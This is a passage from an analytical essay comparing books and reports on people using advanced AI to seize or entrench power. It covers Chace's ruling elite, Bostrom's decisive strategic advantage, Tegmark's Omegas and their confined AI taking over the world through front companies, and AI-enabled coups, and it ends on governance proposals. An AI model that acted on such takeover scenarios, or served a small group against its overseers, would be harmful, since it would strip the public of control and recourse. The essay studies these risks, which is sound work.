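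1. Machines become better and cheaper than people at most jobs. An Oxford Martin School report that the notes cite expected transport and office administration to go first, followed by medicine, law and management.
2. Most people can no longer earn a living, so they depend on payments from the state.
3. The profits go to a minority who own the AI, and before long these people own nearly everything else.
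4. The same minority gets privileged access to technology that improves human minds and bodies, and separates from the rest of the population.
5. The elite suppresses the majority.

The machines do what their owners want throughout. In the reader's notes, the AI of 2015 "simply does what we tell it to", while an AGI could reflect on its goals and change them. Chace expected mass automation within three decades and told Roell that AGI was possibly four to eight decades away. If both guesses were right, the owners would have at least ten years with powerful machines that still obeyed them. Armstrong treated an owner's motives as secondary because he thought nobody could get a very capable AI to do what they wanted. That reason would not apply in those years.

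Mass unemployment on its own is hard to classify as an accident or as misuse, because the software works and the employer installs it to cut costs, not to harm the staff. Misuse begins when the owners use their machines against other people.

Chace explains why the owners would be tempted to separate from everyone else, but he says less about why they would suppress anyone. Fear explains this better than greed, since a majority with votes could raise the owners' taxes or take the machines away. If automation made the economy ten times as large, giving everyone today's average income would cost only a tenth of what it produced, and the owners could keep the rest. Some things would also stay scarce, however cheap food became. Chace asked Roell how such a society would allocate the beachfront properties and the Aston Martins, and an owner who wants the whole coast has a reason to remove other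 people from it.

### Would most people really lose their jobs?

All of this depends on most people losing the ability to earn a living. Other writers Chace recommended to Roell were less sure that this would happen. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, thought many people would need their wages topped up, and the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee thought full employment could continue if the transition went well.

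In *The Economic Singularity*, a post about his next book, Chace (2016) argued that machines already recognised faces better than people and were catching up at speech and language. Most people in rich countries work in service jobs that rely on these abilities. He also doubted that enough new kinds of work would appear, because 90% of Americans were doing jobs that had existed in 1900.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. The farmers' descendants mostly went into occupations that already existed, such as teaching and nursing, so a shortage of new occupations did not cause mass unemployment. Chace needs to show that machines will take over the old occupations as well.

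The economist Robin Hanson thought Chace's new book had not proved its case. In *On Economic Singularity*, he objected that in every previous automation boom, people had pointed to impressive demonstrations and announced that this time was different. He wrote that machines could have been approaching human ability exponentially for centuries and might still have centuries to go. He offered to bet $5,000 against Chace's $100 that AI would not reach full human-level common sense within a decade. AI has since improved far faster than Hanson expected.

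Hanson made another objection that does not depend on the pace of AI. Chace had argued that mass unemployment would reduce demand until the economy shrank, at which point "something will have to be done". Hanson replied that an economy can do fine while the median person's spending falls, as long as average spending grows.

Suppose a town has 100 people who each earn $30,000, and automation cuts 99 of those incomes to $10,000 and raises the other to $5 million. The median income falls by two-thirds, but the average nearly doubles, to $59,900. Spending would shift from basic goods to luxuries, and total sales could still rise. Hanson admitted that this might be ethically lamentable and cause political trouble.

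Hanson meant to correct Chace's economics, but his correction makes Chace's darker outcome more plausible. Owners who needed ordinary people as customers would have a selfish reason to keep them solvent, but that reason disappears if the owners can grow richer by selling to one another.

### Who would the owners be?

Chace worried about what ownership would mean once most people had no part in the economy, but he did not oppose private ownership. He wrote that capitalism and liberal democracy had "served us incredibly well", and he told Roell that inequality was not the biggest problem of 2015.

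The reader's notes describe the technology giants of the time as almost all American, with the notable exception of the Chinese company Baidu. Those companies would not necessarily own the machines later. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that most of the growth in the Industrial Revolution went to new firms, such as those building railways and steel mills. Someone who owned a share of every established business would have missed most of that growth and become relatively poorer.

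That is bad news for today's rich, but it doesn't protect anyone else, because a new elite could suppress people as easily as an old one. Ordinary savers may also find it hard to buy into the new firms. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI. The sultan of Oman could invest in it, but Americans could not hold it directly in their workplace retirement accounts. If Beren and Trammell are both right, the largest gains will go to young private companies, and most people will be unable to buy shares until much of the growth is over.

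Whole countries could be shut out in the same way. Poor countries have usually caught up by importing machinery and know-how that made their workers more productive. Trammell expects full automation to end this kind of catch-up, because the workers would no longer be needed.

Ownership would also give people more power than it does now. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that it is easy to buy equipment but hard to buy talent. Someone who wants to run a brilliant propaganda campaign today has to find brilliant people and persuade them to do it, and some will refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI could do the work, they would only need to pay for more computers.

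### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Suppressing a country takes people to carry out the orders as well as money, and soldiers usually come from the population they would be suppressing. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers sent to fire on crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.

Chace's pages on autonomous weapons suggest how an elite might avoid that problem. According to the reader's notes, he expected fully autonomous weapons to be available within a decade or two to "military forces with deep pockets". He also reported the view that nobody should delegate lethal force to machines, because a machine can never be morally responsible. Such a machine also cannot refuse an order out of conscience, which matters more to a civilian facing it than whether it is morally responsible.

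But those customers are armies, and the owner of a country's automated farms and factories has no robot soldiers unless the government supplies them or allows the owner to build them. Chace's elite could therefore suppress everyone only if it included the people who run the state or could control them. His argument about who gets rich does not show that the rich would also command the army.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari thought the attempt to ban such weapons was futile. In *Week two*, part of a review of Harari's *Homo Deus* (2016), Chace quotes his example of two drones in a fight. One has to wait for a human operator's permission to shoot, so the other will presumably win. Harari added that human soldiers murder, rape and pillage, so even someone who cares more about justice than victory should probably prefer robots. He may be right about battlefields, but when robots are sent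 to control a crowd at home, the discipline that stops them from looting would also stop them from joining the crowd.

Harari shared the worry that rulers would take less care of citizens they no longer needed as workers or soldiers. In a passage that The Long and Short's *Superhuman after all* quotes from his book, he suggests that some elites may then see no point in keeping "masses of useless poor people" healthy. But need was never rulers' only motive, and countries with small armies look after retired people who will never work again. Compassion would still matter, and so would votes, unless the elite had also abolished elections.

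### Who can make sense of the data?

An elite could also control people by knowing a lot about them. According to the reader's notes, Chace wrote that the NSA and GCHQ, its British counterpart, collect and store "gargantuan amounts of data". He also thought that more data is more useful than better data for understanding, predicting and influencing large numbers of people.

Barrat had complained about the NSA too, but Chace noticed a weakness in the spy agencies, which were reportedly desperate for machine-learning experts because they could not match the salaries, lifestyle or "moral prestige" that Google and its rivals offered. The companies had both data and experts, while an agency could have vast amounts of data but lack the people to use it.

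This shortage protects the public a little. An expert who thinks mass surveillance is wrong can work elsewhere, and one who takes the job can still disclose what the agency is doing, as Snowden did. Chace's prediction that professional jobs would disappear applies to spies too. If AI could do the experts' work, the agency could rent more of it instead of recruiting people who might refuse the job or expose the agency.

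### Abundance for everyone

According to the reader's notes, Chace hoped instead for a future in which machines do the work and people pursue their own fulfilment, an idea he took from the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Everyone might receive an income from the state, or people might own the AI in common. He suggested virtual reality for goods that stay scarce. With enough computing power, everyone could have a convincing simulation of a house on the beach, even though only a few people can have a real one.

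Simulated beaches would not give anyone political power, even if they satisfied people who want to hear the waves. A population could be comfortable and entertained but entirely dependent on a few companies that might later change their terms. Chace seems to have seen this, because he wrote in *Two Singularities* that a basic income was not "the real battle". He saw great danger in a world where most people lived on state handouts and only a minority took part in economic life.

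Chace told Roell that the transition was likely to be bumpy, and that if it was too bumpy, civilisations could break down. The same machines could therefore lead to abundance or tyranny, depending on who controlled them during the transition and how frightened people were. He did not estimate how likely either outcome was.

### The Gods and the Useless

Harari described a divided humanity as "the Gods and the Useless", a phrase Chace called "rather brutal". Chace borrowed it for a story set in the 2040s, which ends his three-part blog series, *Bumps on the road to the Economic Singularity*. The series follows the announcement of his 2016 book in his list of posts.

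The series describes two crises before it reaches the 2040s. In Chace's version of the 2020s, self-driving vehicles put millions of American drivers out of work. People in other jobs realise that they will lose theirs too, and some sell their homes for cash. House prices fall sharply and populist politicians gain strength.

Austria then introduces a basic income without waiting for other countries. Rich people move their money abroad before the government can tax it, and the economy collapses. Thousands die in riots around the world as 2030 approaches, and severe repression follows. World leaders eventually agree on a global basic income funded by taxes on the owners of the most advanced AI.

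In Chace's story, most people have no job by the early 2040s but live better than a middle-class American did in the 2010s. They learn, play and socialise, and few mind that the owners of the AI companies are extremely rich. New technology has always reached them quickly, because a company makes more money by selling smartphones to billions of people than by selling diamond-encrusted ones to a few.

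Then progress becomes so fast that new technologies, including those that make people cleverer, replace one another before most people can get them. Suppose each improvement takes five years to spread from the rich to everyone else. If a new one appears every ten years, everyone catches up in between. If a new one appears every year and makes people 10% more capable than the one before, the rich stay five improvements ahead, which makes them about 61% more capable (1.1⁵). Chace had told Roell about Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which has a similar division. In it, the rich upload their minds to fast computers, while poorer people have to live slowly on cheap ones.

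The owners in Chace's story hide the widening gap between themselves and everyone else. They meet other people only in virtual reality, where they can disguise how different they have become, and spend most of their time in secret enclaves with astonishing defences. A small group of owners argues that the secret cannot last. The group believes that as the owners become a different species, they will have to either dominate the rest of humanity or eliminate it.

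The majority is much better off than in the outcome described in the notes on *Surviving AI*, and the danger comes later. Nobody is hungry, and the owners pay their taxes. The repression took place earlier, during the riots before the basic income, and Chace does not blame it on a plot by the owners. The growing difference in ability threatens people in the 2040s, and a generous income does nothing to reduce it.

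Only the emphasis had changed, since Chace had warned in September 2015, two months after *Surviving AI* came out, that the minority might separate from everyone else "cognitively and physically". But the new emphasis makes the threat harder to notice. A voter might object to an elite that starves people, but the people in this story are content until the elite no longer needs their consent.

The idea that the owners must either dominate or eliminate everyone else is less convincing, because they could also slow the release of new enhancements until everyone had the old ones, or give the technology away. In his review of *Homo Deus*, Chace observed that meetings between human groups of unequal ability have rarely gone well for the weaker group. That is a reason to worry about the owners, but conquerors usually wanted land or labour, and Chace's owners have no use for the labour. This makes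 domination less profitable and perhaps makes elimination more tempting.

Chace did not treat this choice as inevitable, and he also wrote a happy version. In it, a group of super-wealthy technology entrepreneurs do not want to become a feared and hated minority, so they find a way to transfer their assets into collective ownership using a blockchain, a shared digital record that no single party has to control. They announce the plan at the end of a rock band's farewell concert, and most other super-wealthy people join them at once.

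That ending depends on the owners' goodwill, which the rest of the story gives reason to doubt. The word "most" is also worrying, because if nine owners in ten gave up their machines, the tenth would be the one least inclined to share and would face fewer rivals.

Chace's titles became more cheerful too. The 2016 book was subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the Death of Capitalism*, while the third edition, *The Economic Singularity* (2020), has "Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism" in its subtitle. That phrase is also listed, with "universal generous income", among the topics of a podcast interview with him, the Future of Life Institute's *From Peak Horse to Peak Human* (2025). A subtitle is weak evidence of what an author believes, but the change suggests that he came to expect private ownership to survive.

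### What do "we" want?

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, published *The Technological Singularity* with MIT Press in 2015. The book examines a range of scenarios without trying to predict which will happen. According to the description on Penguin Random House's website, the possibility of a singularity should make people think seriously about "what we want as a species". Tech-Human's *The Technological Singularity* quotes Shanahan as writing that a singularity would call into question what it means "to be part of the social order".

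But machines take instructions from a company, a government or a person rather than from a whole species, and Chace's owners and their neighbours would answer very differently if asked what "we" want.

Shanahan's subject also overlaps with Chace's on enhanced humans. According to Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book*, the singularity would arrive if AI, cognitively enhanced biological intelligence, or both overtook humans. The Gods in Chace's story are people with enhanced minds, so by this definition they could use wealth from the economic singularity to bring about the technological singularity themselves, without anyone losing control of a machine.

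John Brockman's collection *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015) contains short essays by nearly two hundred scientists and writers, some of whom thought the danger came from people. In "He Who Pays the AI Calls the Tune", Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, expected the coming shock to be caused by machines that sharpen people's perception, rather than by machines that think. People have always had roughly the same eyes and ears as their rivals, so liars and their victims have been fairly evenly matched. Someone with software that reads faces would have an advantage, and Anderson's title suggests that it would go to whoever pays for the software.

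The security expert Bruce Schneier began his essay with the Swiss artists' shopping bot, which Yampolskiy also used as an example. Traditionally, he wrote, people commit crimes and machines are only their tools. As machines become more autonomous, their link to the people who control them weakens, and it gets harder to decide whom to hold responsible. Schneier was writing about broken laws, so his question does not arise for an owner whose machines do nothing illegal.

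### The thief and the owner

A thief and a lawful owner could do similar harm with the same AI-run power grid, but they would face different obstacles. The thief would have to get in, stay hidden and finish before the engineers lock the system. The police, the courts and the owner would all try to stop the crime.

Now suppose the owner is a private company that cuts off a city's power because the mayor wants to tax the company. Its engineers work for the people who gave the order. The company can announce the decision in a press release and keep the power off for years. If freezing residents break into the control room to restore it, the police will arrest them.

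A parliament could make the company's conduct illegal, and many countries have emergency powers that would probably cover it. But an owner has lawful ways to resist. In Chace's Austrian story, the rich move their assets abroad, the government imposes capital controls that only partly work, and voters then vote it out.

The New Atlantis quotes the philosopher John Gray's review of *Homo Deus*, which predicts that governments and powerful corporations will create any new post-human species, and that criminal cartels, terrorist networks and religious cults will then use whatever they can get their hands on. This makes it hard to treat owners and outsiders as separate problems, because the outsiders would be using technology stolen from the owners.

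The obvious defences also conflict. Keeping powerful AI in a few well-guarded places makes it harder to steal but gives its owners more power over everyone else, while spreading it widely weakens the owners but lets more criminals get it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one potential holder in 10,000 would use AI to do terrible harm. If ten companies have it, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 0.1%. If a million people have it, about a hundred of them will be malicious. But a malicious company would control a tenth of the machines, while each malicious person would control a millionth and face many people with machines just as good.

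This calculation treats malice as a fixed trait, which makes the companies look safer than they may be. Chace's owners become dangerous only over time, as they grow richer and cleverer than everyone else and more afraid of being found out, so a company that was safe when it received the technology might not stay safe.

David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists and endorsed *Surviving AI*, later developed this worry on his blog, dw2. In *Singularity Principles*, he places most people at the mercy of "oligarchs" who own AGI systems, and asks whether these owners would care about sharing abundance with anyone else. He lists the hope that rival oligarchs might keep one another in check under naïve solutions. Rivalry sometimes protects people, since an owner who mistreats them may drive them to a competitor. It protects them much less once they have no money, labour or military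 service to offer, because the competitor then has little reason to want them.

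## How did the better-known books treat the same dangers?

Four famous books also considered how people might use advanced AI against one another: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom, Russell and Ord worried more about losing control of machines than about misuse, as Armstrong did. But Bostrom, Tegmark and Ord thought carefully about how a few people might come to rule everyone else, and whether anyone could ever remove them.

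### A lead that nobody can close

The owners in Chace's story pull away from everyone else over decades. In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could pull ahead much faster. He calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. A project with that advantage could set up a singleton with itself in charge. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) explained that the project could then achieve its goals worldwide, "whatever those goals might be". The goals could be the machine's own or those of the people running the project.

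Whether anyone could get so far ahead depends on how fast the machines improve. Bostrom expresses the speed as a fraction, in which *optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system cleverer and *recalcitrance* is how hard it is to improve:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Once a system can do AI research itself, each improvement adds to the research effort. Suppose one project is nine months ahead of another. If going from human level to superintelligence takes three months, the leader finishes six months before its rival reaches human level. If it takes five years, the two projects overlap for most of that time, and each has time to copy the other or call the police.

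Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of all the others. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he says intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it". If so, any project, malicious or well-meaning, would find it hard to gain a decisive advantage. Hanson was right that improvements come from many places, but a few companies now build the most advanced systems, because training them costs so much.

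One of those companies might only need to take over a single country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to do this. According to the report, the risk is much higher if one project is far ahead, but still serious if several are level, because an executive or a head of state could exploit a position they already hold. Small forces have seized countries without AI, and they succeed when the rest of the army stands aside. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

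Bostrom thought that people with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. He also noted that conspirators have reason to fear one another, since anyone who joins a plot might be shut out later. If sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the other twenty-five, and so on.

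AI could remove that restraint. Forethought expects that a ruler could replace even close allies with loyal machines. The ruler would then have nobody left to fear. But the allies can foresee this, which gives them a strong selfish reason to refuse to help at the start, while the ruler still needs them.

Bostrom was less worried about disloyalty inside a project. He distinguished the sponsor's problem of controlling its human developers from the project's problem of controlling its superintelligent machine, and thought ordinary management could largely handle the developers. Background checks and independent monitors might well stop a programmer from sabotaging the system. But these measures would not protect the public if the sponsor were the bad actor.

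### The Omega team

Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* with a story about people who win such a race. A secret group inside a large company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it confined. It first earns money by doing small online jobs. The Omegas use the profits to make films and series, then to sell new technology through a network of companies with hidden owners. They buy or found news channels, earn people's trust, and gradually change how people vote. In the end, a single alliance controlled by the Omegas governs the world.

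Most of these steps look like ordinary business success. No army fires on anyone, and many people become healthier and richer. Tegmark later asks what would happen if the team's leader secretly had the ambitions of Hitler or Stalin. The public would have handed over power before it could learn who was receiving it. Tegmark imagines a state that makes everyone wear a bracelet that reports where they are and what they say.

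Persuasion is probably the least plausible step in the story. Making films that people enjoy is much easier than changing how whole countries vote, and rival parties would be trying to persuade the same voters. Forethought is also unsure how far AI could surpass people at campaigning and political strategy. A million extra engineers would clearly speed up weapons research, but the effect of a million extra campaign advisers is harder to predict.

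### Surveillance and users with evil aims

Russell gives misuse its own chapter in *Human Compatible*. It fills 29 of the main text's 256 pages, or about 11%, although part of it is about job losses. He says in the preface that his main subject is the problem of control, by which he means keeping power over machines more powerful than people.

In the chapter on misuse, Russell writes that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed an enormous staff to listen to calls and read letters. AI could monitor everybody without that staff. It could also find a person's secrets, blackmail them automatically, and adjust its demands to what the victim can pay. Barrat similarly complained about mass surveillance by the NSA, but Russell says more about how someone could use the information against each victim.

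Russell's first chapter gives a different example of manipulation, the algorithms that social media companies use to choose what people see and get as many clicks as possible. Russell argues that these algorithms learn to change the users, and he blames them for a resurgence of fascism, among other things. That is a very large claim, since economic troubles and ordinary politicians also contributed. If he is right about the mechanism, the companies caused this harm by accident while pursuing clicks. A government that owned such a system could misuse the same mechanism by setting it to favour the ruling party.

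Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain what people want and keeps learning from their behaviour. He sees that a machine serving only its owner might lie or steal for a selfish one, so he wants it to give weight to other people's preferences too. In his last chapter, he uses the film villain Dr Evil to make the point that a person with evil aims would not choose that design. He fears that such a person would build a badly designed machine and lose control of it, which is close to Armstrong's reasoning about control.

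### A dystopia that never ends

*The Precipice* is about existential risk, which Ord defines to include any permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. This covers a world where everyone survives under a terrible regime that nobody can ever escape. He sorts these permanent dystopias by who wants them. Competition might push people into one that nobody wants, a small group might force one on everyone else, or most people might want one because their values are mistaken.

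Chace's ruling elite would be an outcome that a small group forces on everyone. Duvenaud's shipping-company problem, in which rivals drop human managers one by one, could lead to an outcome that nobody wants. Overthrowing a dictator would solve Chace's problem but not Duvenaud's.

Ord's estimates suggest that he considered dystopia a smaller danger than unaligned AI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. He gave a group of other human-made risks, which presumably includes dystopia, a combined chance of one in fifty.

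A small change in a regime's stability could greatly affect how long it lasts. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year. It then has about a 13% chance of lasting a century (0.98¹⁰⁰) and practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI reduced the yearly chance of falling to 0.01%, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

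Hadshar gives three reasons why AI could have that effect:

- Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting.
- Human dictators die, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes.
- A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

The list depends on machines that stay loyal for centuries, which nobody knows how to build. Hadshar also makes the more hopeful point that much repression exists because rulers fear losing power. A ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to censor newspapers or torture dissidents, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

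### The eight books side by side

The table's entries for the lesser-read books are less complete than those for the famous books because they draw on interviews with Barrat, extracts from Armstrong, Yampolskiy's chapter headings and related papers, and Chace's blog and a reader's notes.

| Author | Who does the harm | How | Space | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat | Criminals, spies and armies, then the machine itself | Cheap cyberattacks, surveillance, robot weapons | One chapter in 16 is about cyber threats, with other passages elsewhere | Prepare now, with great care |
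| Armstrong | Mostly the machine, sometimes "AI-empowered humans" | Wrong goals, manipulation | A few passages on people | Work out how to state human values |
| Yampolskiy | Thieves and writers of malicious software, as well as badly designed machines | Theft, intelligent viruses | A chapter on theft and a section on hazardous software | Safety engineering and confinement |
| Chace | A rich elite, armies and spy agencies | Ownership of the machines, weapons, data | Pages on each | A basic income or common ownership |
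| Bostrom | A leading project or its machine | A decisive strategic advantage | One chapter, with parts of others | Develop superintelligence for everyone's benefit |
| Tegmark | A secret team, a dictator, users of autonomous weapons | Business, persuasion, total surveillance | The opening story and parts of three chapters | Safety research and limits on weapons |
| Russell | Governments, blackmailers, armies, evil users | Surveillance, manipulation, weapons | One chapter and part of the last | Machines that learn what people want |
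| Ord | Small groups, or nobody in particular | A permanent dystopia | Part of one chapter | Avoid irreversible choices |

Bostrom's "common good principle" says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Ben Goertzel argued in an essay on Bostrom that the book pointed towards heavy regulation, perhaps with only a small set of government-approved researchers allowed to work on advanced AI. If his reading is right, such regulation might prevent careless accidents, but it would give control of a very powerful technology to a small group that could misuse it.

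### Did the lesser-read books name more wrongdoers?

It is only partly true that the lesser-read authors listed more kinds of wrongdoer than the famous ones. Barrat lists criminals, spies, armies and terrorists, but Russell's list is nearly as long. Yampolskiy's chapter on theft names several kinds of wrongdoer, but mostly as people who might rob an inventor. His list of eleven possible makers of malevolent AI is much longer than any in the table, but it comes from *Unethical Research*, which appeared after the book.

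The part about lasting rule holds up better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one needs to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Bostrom addresses correction, since a decisive strategic advantage means that no rival is strong enough to interfere. Tegmark's bracelets would catch anyone who tried to organise resistance. Ord makes permanence part of his definition of catastrophe, but that doesn't show how likely one is.

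Chace comes closest among the lesser-read authors. He describes owners who pull further and further ahead of everyone else, but says less about why a later generation could not reverse this. The question hardly comes up in Barrat's interviews, because he expects the machines to replace the human wrongdoers before long.

The lesser-read authors paid closer attention to harm that needs no superintelligence, such as Barrat's cheap copy of Stuxnet and Yampolskiy's reversed sign. Bostrom's decisive advantage would matter far more if a machine ever gained it, but that machine would have to be far more capable than anything a hacker needs.

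Ordinary AI can also help people who want to rule. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that support authoritarian practices under different kinds of government. The same features recur in democracies and autocracies, including huge central databases, too much reliance on automation and gaps in oversight. None of these requires advanced or even accurate AI, which supports Barrat's decision to treat the years before human-level machines as dangerous in their own right.

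Chace also noticed that a few people could gain power without a coup or a secret project. Experts now take that possibility seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes the centralisation of power among its risks. In one of its examples, the three largest private AI companies gather a critical mass of data and sell it to a government for surveillance. Chace had contrasted such companies with spy agencies that were short of experts, but in this example the companies and the government help each other.

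Defences against small wrongdoers can also strengthen large ones. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expect governments and big companies to protect themselves first, because they have the most to lose and can afford it. Ordinary people and small firms will often depend on the technology giants for protection, much as they do for spam filters. The authors warn that this would concentrate data and power further. The criminals Barrat describes could therefore make the public more dependent on the owners Chace describes.

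### Who cited whom?

Similar ideas are poor evidence that one writer influenced another. In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined a malevolent AI working through ordinary-looking companies, and a year later Tegmark's Omegas used such companies. Each could have taken the idea from older discussions or invented it. Goertzel found that nearly all the core ideas in Bostrom's famous book had appeared earlier, or at about the same time, in Yudkowsky's writings.

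Russell writes that by 2013 he had become convinced that superhuman AI might be the most important question facing humanity. He first tried out his ideas on the public that November, in a London gallery. Barrat's book had come out the month before, but the dates don't show that Russell had read it.

Reference lists are firmer evidence, and the obvious one to check is in the 2018 report on malicious use. The report, which has 26 authors, describes how criminals, terrorists and governments could use AI against computers, physical targets and politics. It explains, for example, why AI might make fraud worse. A swindler can send a crude message to a million people or a carefully researched one to a few. With software that does the research, he could send careful messages to a million.

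The list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but nothing by Barrat or Chace, and no book by Armstrong or Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy's only entry is a 2017 magazine article about AI and cybersecurity. A note in the margin refers to "Armstrong et al., 2014" beside a remark about competing groups neglecting safety, but the list has no matching entry. Armstrong is the sole author of *Smarter Than Us*, so the note probably refers to a paper he wrote with others.

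The report's scope explains some of these absences. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and they left out threats that might follow from mass unemployment. That excluded superintelligence and most of what Chace wrote about. Brundage also knew about at least one book that the report didn't cite. Three years earlier, in his review of Bostrom, he had cited Barrat's *Our Final Invention* as an example of the "journalistic books" on the subject, and he evidently thought Bostrom's book was more rigorous.

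Yampolskiy's influence is easier to show, because he was one of the report's authors. He is listed twenty-fifth in order of contribution, but some of the wording near the end is very close to his. The authors imagine AI with a "just add your own goals" property, and write that the damage would depend on "whose bidding such systems are doing". The first phrase is almost the same as one in Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy*, and the second is almost the same as one in *Unethical Research*, although the only source in the margin of that page is Bostrom. A shared author and two closely matching phrases are much better evidence of influence than a shared idea.

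The authors also say that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed AI and malicious intent. *Unethical Research* had attempted something similar two years earlier, but it is not in the reference list either, perhaps because they did not consider it comprehensive.

Other influence may have come through conversation. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Armstrong, Yampolskiy and Ord attended, as did Jaan Tallinn, who had endorsed Barrat's and Chace's books. The participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so it is unclear how much Armstrong shaped the report.

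The newer work on coups cites the lesser-read authors even less. The reference list in Forethought's report includes Bostrom's and Russell's books, but nothing by Barrat, Armstrong, Yampolskiy or Chace. It also includes a chapter by Bostrom from *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a 2018 collection that Yampolskiy edited. Yampolskiy probably had little influence on the chapter, since editors usually don't and Bostrom had already published the paper elsewhere.

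Tegmark and Ord are missing from that list too. Tegmark's absence is striking because his Omegas take over the world using what the report calls exclusive access to powerful AI. Since the list omits a famous book with a very similar plot, the absence of Chace's ruling elite is only weak evidence that the authors didn't know of it.

Hadshar's profile names none of the four lesser-read authors in its text, notes or reading list. Hadshar also helped write the coup report, so the two sources are not independent. The reading list is mostly recent papers and posts, and it also omits all four famous books. Newer work is already citing the coup report itself, for example *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026).

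## What did these writers propose, and would it bind the people in charge?

These writers proposed remedies ranging from a scientific conference to a superintelligent machine that would police all the others. Most of these would work best against outsiders and dishonest employees, whom companies and governments already want to stop. A company that owns an AI system, or a government that makes the rules, is harder to restrain, and some of the proposals would give one or the other more power.

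### An atomic agency and a conference

When Smithsonian magazine asked Barrat which questions remained unanswered, he replied, "Solutions." He did suggest a partnership between governments and companies in which AI developers would share ideas about security. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to bombs.

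The sharing of ideas that Barrat discussed with the magazine would help against thieves, because a laboratory that discovered how an intruder had copied its software could warn the others. But a company or government that meant to misuse its own AI could attend every meeting, learn from its rivals and still go ahead. Stopping it would take inspectors with a right of entry, and Barrat did not mention inspections to the magazine.

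Even the IAEA's inspectors have trouble with powerful governments. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to inspection, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France do not have to. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. An AI agency with the same rules would bind small countries more tightly than the few that lead in AI. Software is also harder to track than uranium, although the data centres used to train the largest models are difficult to hide.

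The comparison to the IAEA has stayed popular. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, ten years after Barrat made the comparison. Governments had not created such an agency by December 2026.

Barrat also wanted AI researchers to hold a meeting like the one biologists held in 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had learned in the early 1970s to splice DNA from one species into another. They paused some of their experiments and met to agree on safety rules, which Barrat summed up as "don't track the DNA out on your shoes". Yampolskiy and Fox admired the same meeting. They noted that its guidelines prohibited some experiments, such as cloning pathogens, and that scientists largely complied even though cheating could have given them a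 competitive advantage.

The biologists had practical reasons to comply. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar guidelines a condition of its grants, so a university laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. Careless researchers also risked infecting themselves. Neither reason restrains a government with a secret programme. In the same decade the Soviet Union set up a network of laboratories that used the new genetic methods to develop more dangerous germs, although it had signed a treaty against biological weapons.

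AI researchers held their own Asilomar meeting in January 2017, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Two of them were that superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation, and that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, but their companies went on to race one another, and the principles included no penalties to make them stop.

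The site is still used for this purpose. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts met there in April 2026 to discuss how AI may affect the dangers of nuclear and biological weapons.

### Review boards and a new crime

Yampolskiy and Fox wanted expert boards to review AI research before it began, as hospitals and universities review experiments on people. A board would decide whether each proposal concerned narrow AI, such as software that sorts mail or checks spelling, or might lead to AGI. It could then supervise an AGI project, limit its funding, or ban all or part of it. It would encourage safety research unless the risks outweighed the likely benefits.

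That dividing line looks worse now than when it was proposed. Language models began as programs that predict the next word of a text, and a board in 2013 would probably have grouped them with spellcheckers. They have since become the most general AI systems in use.

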